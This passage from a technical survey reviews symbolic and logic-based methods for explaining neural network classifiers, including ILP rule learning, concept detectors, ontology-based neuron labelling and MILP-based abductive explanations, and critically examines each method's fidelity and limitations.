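For one image, this produced three positive and four negative examples, and Aleph found a single clause that classified all seven correctly. In the notation used for trains, it amounts to:

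Target(x) ← Contains(x, y), Green(y), Contains(x, z), Blue(z), Left_Of(y, z)

This is the concept the network was trained on. For a second image, Aleph found a different clause with the same meaning.

The seven examples contain at most four different images, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The program creates an example for every relation, but "green is left of blue" and "blue is right of green" lead to the same swap. Three cells allow only three swaps, so the examples can include only the original image and at most three swapped versions.

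### Where the tower rule went wrong

In a harder test, the network had to recognise towers of three squares. The bottom square must be blue, and the two above it must be green and cyan, in either order. Working through the method for a tower with green on cyan on blue gives these examples:

| Stack, from top to bottom | Origin | Number of examples | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, cyan, blue | original image | 1 | positive |
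| cyan, green, blue | green and cyan swapped | 4 | positive |
| green, blue, cyan | cyan and blue swapped | 4 | negative |
| blue, cyan, green | green and blue swapped | 2 | negative |

Touching squares produce four examples because four relations hold between them. The totals match the five positive and six negative examples that Rabold and colleagues report.

Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square be on another square. It accepts the stack in the last row, which has green at the bottom, so it classifies 9 of the 11 examples correctly. The rule "cyan is above blue and green is above blue" fits all 11 and uses only the given colours and relations, so the error came from Aleph's search, not the vocabulary.

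The sample also has gaps, because swapping squares within a stack never pulls the stack apart or introduces a new colour. No example can therefore show that the squares must touch. When Rabold and colleagues kept a fourth cell, which added some background, Aleph learned that cyan must be above blue. That rule still accepts a stack with green at the bottom, blue in the middle and cyan on top. The researchers describe both rules as too general.

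Errors can also enter before Aleph starts. If LIME gives a square a low score, the program discards it, so it cannot appear in any clause. Because the cut-off is 0.8, an image to which the network gives a score of 0.75 counts as a negative example, even though that score indicates a likely member of the class. The researchers also chose the six relations by hand, knowing what the network had to learn.

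The method has the advantage of testing the network on deliberately altered images. But the swaps rely on cells of equal size, and the parts of a real photograph have irregular outlines. Rabold and colleagues left real images for later work.

### Detectors for noses, mouths and eyes

Instead of cutting up the image, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, look for concepts in the network's internal activity. Each layer of an image network produces a grid of activations, and each position in the grid corresponds to a region of the image. For a concept c, such as "nose", they train a simple detector that reports the concept wherever

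⟨v_c, v⟩ > t_c

Here v is the list of activations around a position, v_c is a list of learned weights, and t_c is a threshold. The angle brackets mean that the detector multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training requires images with the concept's location marked. Rabold and colleagues used 500 of these for each concept, including 48 held back for testing. Repeated training runs gave different weights, so they averaged the weights.

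Rabold and colleagues tried the method on three networks that distinguish normal faces from scrambled ones, in which the eyes, nose and mouth have changed places. The detectors located these parts only roughly. The area shared by the detected and true regions, divided by the total area the two cover, was 0.35 for the eyes in one network, VGG16, and above 0.22 in general. The researchers suspect that the low resolution of the activation grids is the cause. The rules may not need precise outlines, though, because the program reduces each part to a single central point before it works out which parts are above or to the left of others.

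Aleph then learned from 100 images, labelled with the network's predictions. For VGG16, it found this clause:

Face(x) ← Contains(x, a), Nose(a), Contains(x, b), Mouth(b), Top_Of(a, b), Contains(x, c), Top_Of(c, a)

In words, an image is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. Aleph found the same rule for a second network, ResNeXt. The rule for the third, AlexNet, requires a part above and to the left of the nose and also above the mouth. On 1,998 test images, the rules gave the same answer as their networks 99.60% of the time for VGG16, 99.75% for ResNeXt and 99.05% for AlexNet. The test images apparently include the 100 that Aleph learned from, but these are too few to account for the high agreement.

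A more serious problem is that a rule could score this well without describing the networks. Each network classified more than 99% of the images correctly, so any rule that captures how the data set was made will agree with all three. The clause for VGG16 doesn't mention eyes. It doesn't need to if the scrambled images only exchange features among the four usual places, because then only a normal face has a nose with something above it and a mouth below. The rule and the network might classify an image with two ears in place of the eyes differently, but the data set has no such image.

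If a detector can recognize noses from a network's activations, the activations contain information about noses, but the network may not use that information for its prediction. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts they chose may not match the features the network relies on.

### Switching off the concepts in a rule

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, a method that builds concepts from a convolutional network's filters, each of which responds to one kind of visual pattern. CoReX estimates how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed to a prediction and keeps the most relevant ones as concepts. Aleph then learns rules about which concepts are present and how they are arranged. People can name a filter by looking at the image regions where it matters most. Other methods take names from an ontology.

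Finzel and colleagues first switched off all filters that fell below the relevance threshold. They then also switched off the filters that appear in the rules, and compared the network's performance. The table gives performance as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Task | Images | Fidelity of the rules | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, rule filters also off |
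|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or scrambled face | training | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Normal or scrambled face | test | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Woman or man | test | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapot or vase | training | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | test | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

Fidelity is nearly the same in every row, but removing the rule's concepts has different effects. Without them, the network can no longer recognise faces reliably, yet it still identifies every teapot. The filters in the teapot rules are therefore not necessary, although the network may normally use them and have others that can replace them. The difference could also come partly from the number of filters, since the face rules involved 31 or 44 and the teapot rules only 10. Switching off the same number of filters at random would help to show whether it matters more which filters are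 removed or how many.

CoReX also shows how a threshold can cause an error. The rules rejected one teapot that the network had classified correctly. The spout was not relevant enough in that image for the program to record it, so Aleph could not use it.

In another case, the rules for recognising women included a concept that was actually an artefact at the image border. When Finzel and colleagues told Aleph not to use this concept, it found other rules that covered all the same images except one, an outlier with the artefact. They present this as a way to correct the explanation with human knowledge, but it changes only the rules, not the network. If the network does rely on the border, the rules no longer show that fault.

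In a separate test with bird photographs, four experts ranked explanations by how useful they were for telling species apart. They preferred rules combined with heat maps to either alone. Their rankings agreed moderately well for sparrows (0.70) but hardly at all for blackbirds (0.18), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is random.

### Formulas over labelled concepts

Another approach is to build a network that has to work with named concepts. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero et al., 2021) uses two networks for images. The first turns the image into scores between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "black wings". The second, the logic explained network (LEN), predicts the class from these scores alone. In an example from *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* (Ciravegna, Giannini et al., 2023), the LEN identifies a warbler by its black wings, its black head and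 the absence of a red beak. A LEN can also serve as a surrogate for a black-box model.

With a hundred or more concepts, the formulas would be far too long, so the network must learn to use only a few. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, select them by their weights. For each concept j, they add up the absolute values of the weights leading from it into the network, which gives a total γ_j. They convert the totals into shares that sum to 1:

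α_j = exp(γ_j/τ) / Σ_l exp(γ_l/τ)

The smaller τ is, the larger the share given to the concept with the largest total. The network divides each share by the largest share to give every concept a relevance between 0 and 1, then multiplies each concept's score by its relevance. Training also penalises the entropy of the shares, −Σ α_j log α_j, which is lowest when one concept has a share of 1 and the rest have 0. This pushes the network towards using fewer concepts.

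Suppose the totals for "black wings", "red beak" and "long tail" are 4, 3.8 and 1, and τ is 1. Their relevances are then 1, 0.82 and 0.05. Only concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5 can appear in the formula, so "long tail" drops out. The program then rounds the scores of the remaining concepts to 0 or 1 and lists the network's answers for real images:

| Black wings | Red beak | Is it this species? |
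|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 1 | 0.2 → 0 | yes |
| 0.8 → 1 | 0.7 → 1 | no |
| 0.3 → 0 | 0.1 → 0 | no |

Each row with the answer "yes" becomes a conjunction, and the program joins different conjunctions with "or". Here there is only one, so the formula is:

Species ↔ Black_Wings ∧ ¬Red_Beak

The weights thus determine which concepts the formula may use, but the formula comes from the network's predictions. The program starts with the conjunctions that cover the most images and adds more only while this improves accuracy on held-out data.

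Both steps lose information. Rounding treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, though the network may treat them differently. The formula also ignores the small influence that "long tail" still has on the prediction. The formulas of Barbiero and colleagues agreed with the network 99.9% of the time on bird images, but only 79% of the time on intensive-care records. When they trained the network on different parts of the bird data, the choice of concepts was also unstable, scoring only 36% on a measure of how often the same concepts recurred.

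Learned rules can also fail on combinations of concepts that never occurred in the data. In one test by Ciravegna and colleagues, a network recognised handwritten digits and a LEN classified them as even or odd. One formula defined an even digit as one that is not 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. This works as long as the first network recognises some digit, but if it recognises none, the formula classifies the image as even.

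The labels used to train the concept detector can also be misleading. The bird data set has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with notes on visible features. Ciravegna and colleagues found these notes noisy, so they marked a feature as present in every photograph of a species if at least half of that species' photographs had it. A photograph can therefore have the label "black wings" even if the bird's wings are out of view. The detector may then learn to recognise the species and report its typical features, so the formula would describe the species rather than what is visible in the photograph.

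Ciravegna and colleagues regard the need for labelled concepts as the main limitation of LENs, and newer systems try to remove that need. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses a vision-language model to propose concepts from the training images and then check whether a new image contains them. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) presents a system that groups similar image content into symbols without labels and learns clauses over them, but leaves spatial information for future work. Both systems learn rules to make their own predictions, so they don't explain a network that is already in use.

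### Rules that replace part of the network

Flügel and Mossakowski (2026), in *HyDI*, also use rules to make predictions, but combine them with a neural network. They work with molecules, where atoms and bonds already serve as symbols, and consider learning rules directly from the input infeasible for images. Their system assigns molecules to 1,808 classes from ChEBI, an ontology of chemical compounds. A graph network predicts all the classes. For the 825 most specific ones, the ILP system Popper also tries to learn a rule from the true classes rather than the network's predictions. The system then uses either the rule or the network for each of these classes, depending on which did better on held-out validation data, and uses the rule if they tie.

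One such rule is for pyrazoles, a class of ring-shaped compounds:

Pyrazole(x) ← Has_Atom(x, y), Nitrogen(y), Aromatic_Bond(y, z), Nitrogen(z)

The rule requires a molecule to have two nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond. The rule itself makes the prediction, so there is no separate model it could misrepresent. But it applies only to molecules that the network classifies as diazoles, a broader class, and the explanation shown to users marks that condition as "not verified".

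Rules replaced the network for 314 of the 1,808 classes. On those 314, the average F1 score fell from about 0.69 to 0.66. On the 24 of them that used rules from one of Popper's three settings, it fell from 0.67 to 0.48. The average over all 1,808 classes fell only from 0.737 to 0.731, but most of those classes still used the network.

Flügel and Mossakowski attribute part of this drop to the small validation sets. Some classes had only two or three positive validation examples, so a poor rule could be chosen by chance. Other errors occur because the rules' vocabulary is too limited. Diterpenes have 20 carbon atoms, but the rules have no practical way to count atoms. The correct definition of some steroids depends on whether a group has the β-configuration, and no predicate expresses this. The best available substitute was a different label for spatial arrangement that happens to coincide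 with it in most of the data.

Popper's search introduces errors of its own. It minimises

size + α · FN + β · FP

where size is the length of the rule, FN the number of positive examples it misses, and FP the number of negative examples it wrongly covers. Flügel and Mossakowski tried three settings of α and β. For the same class of steroids, tripling the penalty for misses gave a rule that found every member in the test data, but only 60% of the molecules it accepted belonged to the class. Tripling the penalty for false alarms gave a rule that made none but missed a third of the members. Neither setting found the rule with the substitute label, although the vocabulary could express it. For 149 classes, Popper found no rule under any setting within its limit of 60 seconds.

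Flügel and Mossakowski acknowledge that HyDI's rules reveal nothing about the network's inner workings, so the problem of fidelity does not arise. A chemist can check the pyrazole rule against a molecule's structure, but HyDI provides no rules for the 1,494 classes that the network still predicts.

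## Describing hidden neurons with an ontology

Researchers also use ontologies to describe what happens inside a neural network. Some train small classifiers that detect a concept from the activations of many neurons, and others look for a description of each neuron separately. Both groups write their descriptions in the formal language of the ontology.

### Class expressions

Most of this work uses description logics, a family of languages for building descriptions out of named classes and relations. Such a description is called a class expression. In this notation, the body of the rule for eastbound trains becomes:

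Train ⊓ ∃has_car.(Short ⊓ Closed)

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃has_car means "has at least one car that is". The expression describes trains with a car that is both short and closed. Description logics also have ⊔ for "or", ¬ for "not", and ways to count, such as ≥ 2 has_car.Long for "has at least two long cars".

An ontology adds statements about how classes relate, such as Peaked_Roof ⊑ Closed, which means that every car with a peaked roof is closed. With this statement, a reasoner (a program that derives what follows from given statements) can conclude that Michalski's first eastbound train fits the expression.

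Unlike a clause, a class expression has no variables. This keeps it short, but in standard description logics it also means that no expression can specify that a chain of bonds leads back to its starting atom. Chemical ontologies therefore need predefined classes for rings.

### Reading concepts from activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, worked with pictures of trains inspired by Michalski's. They trained three image networks, each to recognise one type of train. Each network learned from 25,000 images, and the training used no labels other than the type. All three reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers also wrote an ontology that defines the types. For type B it includes:

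TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain

The symbol ≡ means that both sides describe the same things. Other statements link these classes to what is visible in the picture. For example, a train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train, and a freight wagon is a wagon that carries shapes other than circles.

To find out which concepts apply to an image, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a mapping network for each concept. It takes about 10,500 activations from the last layers of the main network and outputs whether the concept applies. Each mapping network has either a single neuron or three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. They trained each one on 800 labelled images and left the main network unchanged.

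Suppose the main network classifies an image as type B, and the mapping networks detect a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train. The reasoner then looks for a justification, which is a minimal set of facts and ontology statements that entails this classification. Here the justification consists of the facts LongTrain(i) and FreightTrain(i), where i is the image, and the two definitions above.

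For the four concepts easiest to read from each network, the mapping networks were 94% to 99.5% accurate. Most didn't need all 10,500 activations. For the class of war trains, four activations gave 99% accuracy, compared with 97% for the full set. The researchers then looked for justifications for 1,000 images per network. All the justifications for an image were correct in 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of cases for the three networks.

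"Correct" here means that the mapping networks were right about the concepts in the justification, not that the main network used those concepts. The definition of type B comes from the ontology, so the justification would look the same if the network had learned some other rule that gives the same answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this, and compare their justifications to the reasons people come up with when asked to explain a choice they have already made.

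Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, used the mapped concepts to induce a theory of how the main network classifies images, instead of using the ready-made definitions. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, reports the fidelity of these theories. Their average agreement with the three networks ranged from 98.8% to 99.8% of images with concepts that describe whole trains, such as "passenger train", and from 94.6% to 98.2% with concepts that describe wagons, such as "has a long wagon".

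These figures are less impressive than they look. The theories built from whole-train concepts agreed with the dataset's definitions 100% of the time, so they had recovered the rule behind the labels. As with the scrambled faces, any network that is 99% accurate will agree with that rule on about 99% of images.

### Labels for single neurons

Mapping networks require someone to choose the concepts in advance and label images for each one. Concept induction instead searches a large ontology for a concept that fits a given neuron. Images that strongly activate the neuron form the set P of positive examples, and images that activate it weakly or not at all form the set N of negative ones. With the ontology and the facts about the images as background knowledge K, the learner looks for a class expression E such that

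K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N

This is the ILP task with a class expression in place of a clause. When no expression separates the sets perfectly, the learner returns the best approximation. A common score is coverage, the share of examples that the expression classifies correctly.

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied this to a network that sorted photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They studied the 64 neurons of one layer near the output. For each neuron, an image was a positive example if it produced at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, and a negative one if it produced at most 20%. The photographs came with lists of the objects in them, and the researchers linked these objects to a hierarchy of about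 two million classes derived from Wikipedia. A fast learning algorithm called ECII then proposed a label for each neuron.

To test a label, the researchers searched Google Images for it and ran the network on the results. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of these new images activated the neuron. The table shows some of the labels, with the percentage of images found under each label that activated the neuron and the percentage of images found under other labels that did.

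| Label | Coverage | Images of the label | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 89% | 16% |
| crosswalk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% |
| building | 0.997 | 89% | 72% |
| central reservation (of a road) | 0.986 | 96% | 85% |
| casserole | 0.999 | 45% | 36% |
| plank and casserole | 0.998 | 4% | 4% |

The new images were necessary because coverage was above 0.96 for every active neuron, including those whose labels failed completely. Coverage can be this high when few images come close to a neuron's maximum. If 5 images in 1,000 are positive examples, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.995.

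Twenty neurons had confirmed labels. In a statistical test on a further set of images, all except the one labeled "building" activated significantly more strongly for images that matched their label than for other images.

It is unclear how strongly a neuron had to respond in these tests. Dalal and colleagues give the threshold as 80% of the maximum, which is 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron, and report that 43 of 47 crosswalk images reached it. But they also report a mean activation of 4.17 for the 47 images. Those 43 images alone would bring the mean to about 8 if each had reached 8.72. The figures make more sense if any activation above zero counted. A later version of the study, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), says only that the neuron "activates".

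A confirmed label can also be a poor guide to what is in an image. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a crosswalk. At the rates in the table, the crosswalk neuron would respond to about 35% of all photographs, 9% with a crosswalk and 26% without one. Only about a quarter of the photographs that activate it would therefore show a crosswalk. Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of roads also activate this neuron.

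The 2024 study compared concept induction with two methods that use other neural networks to propose labels. It found 19 distinct validated labels for concept induction, 12 for the language model GPT-4, and 5 for CLIP-Dissect, which matches images to 20,000 common English words. However, GPT-4 had validated labels for the most neurons, with 25 against 19 for concept induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect. Concept induction's choices are easier to trace because they follow from stated facts about the images.

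Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and a different set of scene photographs, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the statistical test. The method therefore works on more than one network, but its limitations carry over too. The neuron labeled "fence" responded to 99% of fence images but also to 78% of the others. Another neuron is labeled "broccoli and cheese", a concept that seems unlikely to help a network distinguish bathrooms, highways and snowy mountains. That neuron may respond to something that pictures of food share with pictures of kitchens or dining rooms.

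### Measured patches of farm photographs

All these labels name objects, because the facts about each image were lists of objects. In November 2026, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, by Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, instead used measurements of an image's appearance to describe what networks pick up from the background of a photograph.

Earlier work had shown that the background can affect a network's predictions. Researchers trained networks on whole photographs of plants, then tested them on patches of 20 × 20 pixels from the four corners and the centre. Most patches showed little or nothing of what the network was supposed to recognise. Even so, networks trained to tell crops from weeds on the WeedCrop dataset classified 91% of the patches correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Uneven class sizes explained only part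 of such results. The rest suggests contextual bias, meaning that the networks rely on cues such as soil texture, lighting or framing.

The new study describes each patch with 338 measurements in 13 families. One family covers the strength and direction of edges. Another consists of Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and angle, and a third, Tamura texture, covers properties such as coarseness and contrast. The researchers divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made each interval a class in the ontology. A class expression can then look like this:

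Image ⊓ ∃hasGabor2.[0.105, 0.150]

It describes patches for which one particular Gabor measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150.

Dalal and colleagues covered five datasets, four network designs, the five patch positions, and three depths within each network (mid, mid-deep and deep). At each depth they chose 50 neurons whose activation varied a lot and correlated with the network's confidence in its predictions. Each "neuron" is a whole channel, measured as one filter's responses averaged over the patch. They then used 70% of the patches to search for an expression for each neuron and each suitable family of measurements, with DL-Learner, which is slower but more thorough than ECII.

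The other 30% served as a test. An expression passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher for patches that fit the expression than for those that didn't, and if Cliff's delta, which measures the size of the difference, was at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is calculated by pairing every patch that fits with every patch that doesn't. It is the share of pairs in which the fitting patch has the higher activation minus the share in which it has the lower one. A delta of 0.33 means that the fitting patch has the higher activation in about two pairs out of three.

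The study started from 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. DL-Learner found an expression for 77,027 of them. The researchers could test 48,013 of these, and 13,164 (27.4%) were significant. Chance alone would produce about 2,400 significant results, so most of the associations are probably real.

The pass rate fell with depth:

| Family of measurements | Mid | Mid-deep | Deep |
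|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 64.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Gabor filters | 60.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Tamura texture | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier (spatial frequencies) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| First four moments of intensity | 17.5% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| All families (average over datasets and positions) | 40.2% | 26.9% | 12.0% |

Some of the overall decline comes from the choice of tests. The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet, choose which families to test at which depth, and it assigned edges and Gabor filters, the two most successful families, only to the mid layers. But the rate also fell steadily for Tamura texture, the Chebyshev–Fourier measurements and the moments of intensity, which were tested at all three depths. The rate for multiscale histograms was low at every depth, between 3.3% and 6.0%. Dalal and colleagues suggest that networks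 encode context most prominently in their intermediate layers. Another possibility is that deep neurons respond to context just as much, but to combinations of properties that measurements of texture and intensity can't capture.

No patch position stood out across the datasets. The centre had the highest pass rate for WeedCrop and the lowest for Oxford, a dataset of flowers.

The main question is whether networks with more contextual bias have more neurons that these expressions can describe. The study measures bias by how far accuracy on patches exceeds random guessing.

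| Dataset | Accuracy on patches | Random guessing | Difference (points) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50.0% | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50.0% | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 33.6% | 20.0% | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.7 | 28.0% |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that stronger bias does not necessarily come with a higher pass rate. Sugarcane has the highest rate but only moderate bias, while Cassava has strong bias and the lowest rate.

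This conclusion depends on how one measures both quantities. Differences in percentage points are hard to compare between a dataset with two classes and one with 102. Dividing accuracy by the rate of random guessing instead gives Sugarcane the most bias (1.9 times chance), followed by WeedCrop, Oxford, Cassava and OpenSprayer (1.4 times), which is almost the same order as the pass rates. But this ratio can't exceed 2 when there are only two classes, and five datasets are too few to settle the matter. Cassava's last place also depends on the minimum difference required to pass. Its tests were statistically significant 54% of the time, nearly as often as Sugarcane's, but most of the differences were too small.

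The study also does not compare background patches with patches that show the plant itself. A neuron that responds to edges in the soil may respond to edges on a leaf in the same way, so finding an expression for it on background patches doesn't show that it specialises in background. Dalal and colleagues state that their associations do not establish which features influence the networks' decisions, and propose changing the features to find out.

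### Ontologies and graph networks

Molecules are easier to connect to an ontology than photographs, because their atoms and bonds already have names. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues, 2021) used this to put the output of GNNExplainer into words. GNNExplainer picks out the small part of a graph that most influences a graph network's prediction. For a molecule, it highlights some atoms and bonds, and the user has to recognise that they form, say, a carbon ring.

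The network in the experiment classified molecules as mutagenic or not with 85% accuracy. A program translated each molecule into facts in the vocabulary of a mutagenesis ontology, and DL-Learner searched for class expressions that separate the molecules the network classified as mutagenic from the rest. It searched once using the whole molecules and once using only the parts that GNNExplainer had selected. The two searches produced a pool of 26 expressions, such as "has a nitrogen dioxide group" and "has a phenanthrene structure". Chemists know the phenanthrene structure as a strong sign of mutagenicity, but users could not have identified it from GNNExplainer's output.

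To explain a single prediction, a reasoner finds the expressions that hold for the molecule and gives a justification for each. In one example, the molecule contains a hetero-aromatic ring of five atoms, and every such ring is a ring of size five, so the molecule fits the expression "has a ring of size five". Himmelhuber and colleagues argue that these justifications add causal information from expert knowledge. In this example, though, the expert knowledge only places one kind of ring within a broader kind. It doesn't explain why such a ring would cause mutations or why the network would respond to it.

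Many of the expressions are also weak. The researchers kept any expression that matched the network's classifications more than 50% of the time. Those learned from whole molecules averaged only 56% for mutagenic predictions and 59% for the others. One explanation given for mutagenic predictions is "has a carbon atom", which always applied.

A further score, meant to show which explanations to trust, is the share of the atoms or bonds an expression relies on that GNNExplainer also selected. If an expression holds because of a methyl group with three bonds, and GNNExplainer selected two of them, the score is 2/3. Himmelhuber and colleagues call this fidelity, but it measures overlap between two explanations rather than agreement with the network's predictions. The score is only as reliable as GNNExplainer, whose accuracy they assume. For mutagenic predictions, expressions averaged 0.99, but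 a high score was expected because they were learned from GNNExplainer's own selections.

The score may still help detect errors. For mutagenic predictions, it averaged 0.96 when the network was right and 0.66 when it was wrong. For the other predictions, the averages were 0.82 and 0.44. The network made only 55 wrong predictions in all, and the researchers say the gap may not be enough to identify a wrong classification.

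### From a label to a prediction

A mapping network is a probe, a classifier that predicts a concept from another network's activations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one of the main challenges of probing is that it detects correlations rather than causal variables. As with the nose detectors of Rabold and colleagues, the probed network may not use the information that the probe finds.

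Under the ontology's definitions, a train's length has no bearing on whether it is type C, yet a mapping network could detect "long train" from the train network for type C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to the data, since most type C trains in the images were long. The network may have learned to use length as a shortcut, in which case it will make mistakes on short type C trains. Or it may encode length without using it. The mapping network would be equally accurate in both cases, so only an intervention, such as changing the activations that carry the concept, could distinguish them.

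The same applies to labels for single neurons. A neuron that responds to crosswalks affects the prediction "street" only through its connections to the output, and those may be weak. Other neurons may also make it redundant. In the network trained on SUN2012, six neurons have the label "snowy mountain", so the network might recognise snowy mountains just as well without one of them. CoReX's teapot filters turned out unnecessary in this way.

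Labeling can also leave out neurons that affect predictions. In the 2023 scene network, 44 of the 64 neurons had no confirmed label. Some of these never responded to any image, but the others can influence a prediction as much as the labeled neurons. An explanation that lists only "crosswalk" and "road" for a street scene may therefore omit much of what produced the prediction.

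## Proving that a few feature values are enough

A search for exceptions can miss some, as Geng and colleagues found with neural networks. Ruling out every exception requires a proof, which needs the network's weights. The methods below therefore translate the network into constraints instead of treating it as a black box, and a solver checks all possible inputs at once.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

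*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves a loan for a 30-year-old applicant with an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history. If the network approves everyone with a job and a good loan history, whatever their income and age, then the job and the loan history are enough for the prediction.

Let v be the input to explain, c the class that the network N gives it, and F the set of all possible inputs. An abductive explanation is a minimal set X of features for which

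∀x ∈ F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X, then N(x) = c

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of features for which

∃x ∈ F: xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y, and N(x) ≠ c

Keeping the features in X at their values guarantees the class, while changing features in Y alone can alter it. A minimal set no longer has its property if any feature is removed.

A network with three inputs shows how this works. Each input is 0 or 1, and the network answers "yes" if

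2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₃ − x₁) > 0.5

where ReLU(a) is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. When x₁ is 0, the score on the left equals x₃. When x₁ is 1, it equals 2x₂. The table gives all the explanations for three inputs that get the answer "yes".

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| (1, 1, 1) | {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₂}, {x₁, x₃} |
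| (0, 0, 1) | {x₁, x₃} | {x₁}, {x₃} |

The explanation for (0, 0, 1) is "x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1". It includes an absent feature, which the rules of Srinivasan and colleagues could not include.

In every row, each abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one, and this is always true. If the two had no feature in common, changing only the contrastive features could change the class while the abductive features kept their values, so the abductive explanation would not guarantee the class. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so a complete list of one kind is enough to work out the other. For (1, 1, 1), {x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are contrastive explanations, so an abductive explanation must contain x₂ and either x₁ or x₃.

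### Turning a network into constraints

Most of the network is already linear, since each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum. Only the ReLU needs special treatment. Queiroz and colleagues use an encoding with two extra variables for each neuron, s and z:

weighted sum = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

z = 1 → y ≤ 0

z = 0 → s ≤ 0

Here y is the neuron's output, s is how far the weighted sum falls below zero, and z must be 0 or 1. Whichever value z takes, either y or s has to be 0. If the weighted sum is −3, for example, the only solution is y = 0 and s = 3, which gives the correct output.

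For the three-input network, the constraints are

x₁ + x₂ − 1 = y₁ − s₁

x₃ − x₁ = y₂ − s₂

2y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.5

together with the conditions on z for each neuron. The last line requires the answer to be "no". A mixed integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which handles linear constraints over both ordinary and whole-number variables, then looks for values that satisfy everything. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that there is no solution, it has proved that the answer is always "yes".

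### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied this idea to neural networks in 2019. Like the sample-based method of Marques-Silva and colleagues, their algorithm starts with every feature fixed and frees one at a time, but it asks the solver for a counterexample instead of looking for one in a table. If there is one, the feature goes back to its fixed value. If not, it stays free for the rest of the run. For the input (1, 1, 0), the algorithm proceeds like this:

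| Feature to free | Still fixed | Solver's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | (0, 1, 0) gives "no" | keep x₁ fixed |
| x₂ | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 | (1, 0, 0) gives "no" | keep x₂ fixed |
| x₃ | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | no counterexample | leave x₃ free |

In the last step, x₁ and x₂ make y₁ equal to 1. The score is then at least 2 whatever x₃ is, so it can't be 0.5 or less. The rule "if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the answer is yes" therefore holds for every input.

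Here too, the order in which features are freed can change the result. For (1, 1, 1), freeing x₁ first leads to {x₂, x₃}, while freeing x₃ first leads to {x₁, x₂}. A minimal explanation also need not be the shortest. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the second and third features together form a minimal explanation, even though the first feature alone would have been enough.

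The algorithm can't test each feature separately and then free every one that passes, because freeing them together may change the answer. For (1, 1, 1), the answer stays "yes" when only x₁ is free and when only x₃ is free, but with both free, (0, 1, 0) is a counterexample. The algorithm can safely fix all the features that fail, though. If changing one feature alone can alter the class, that feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, so it belongs to every abductive explanation. Programs can look for such features in parallel.

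### Why the proofs are expensive

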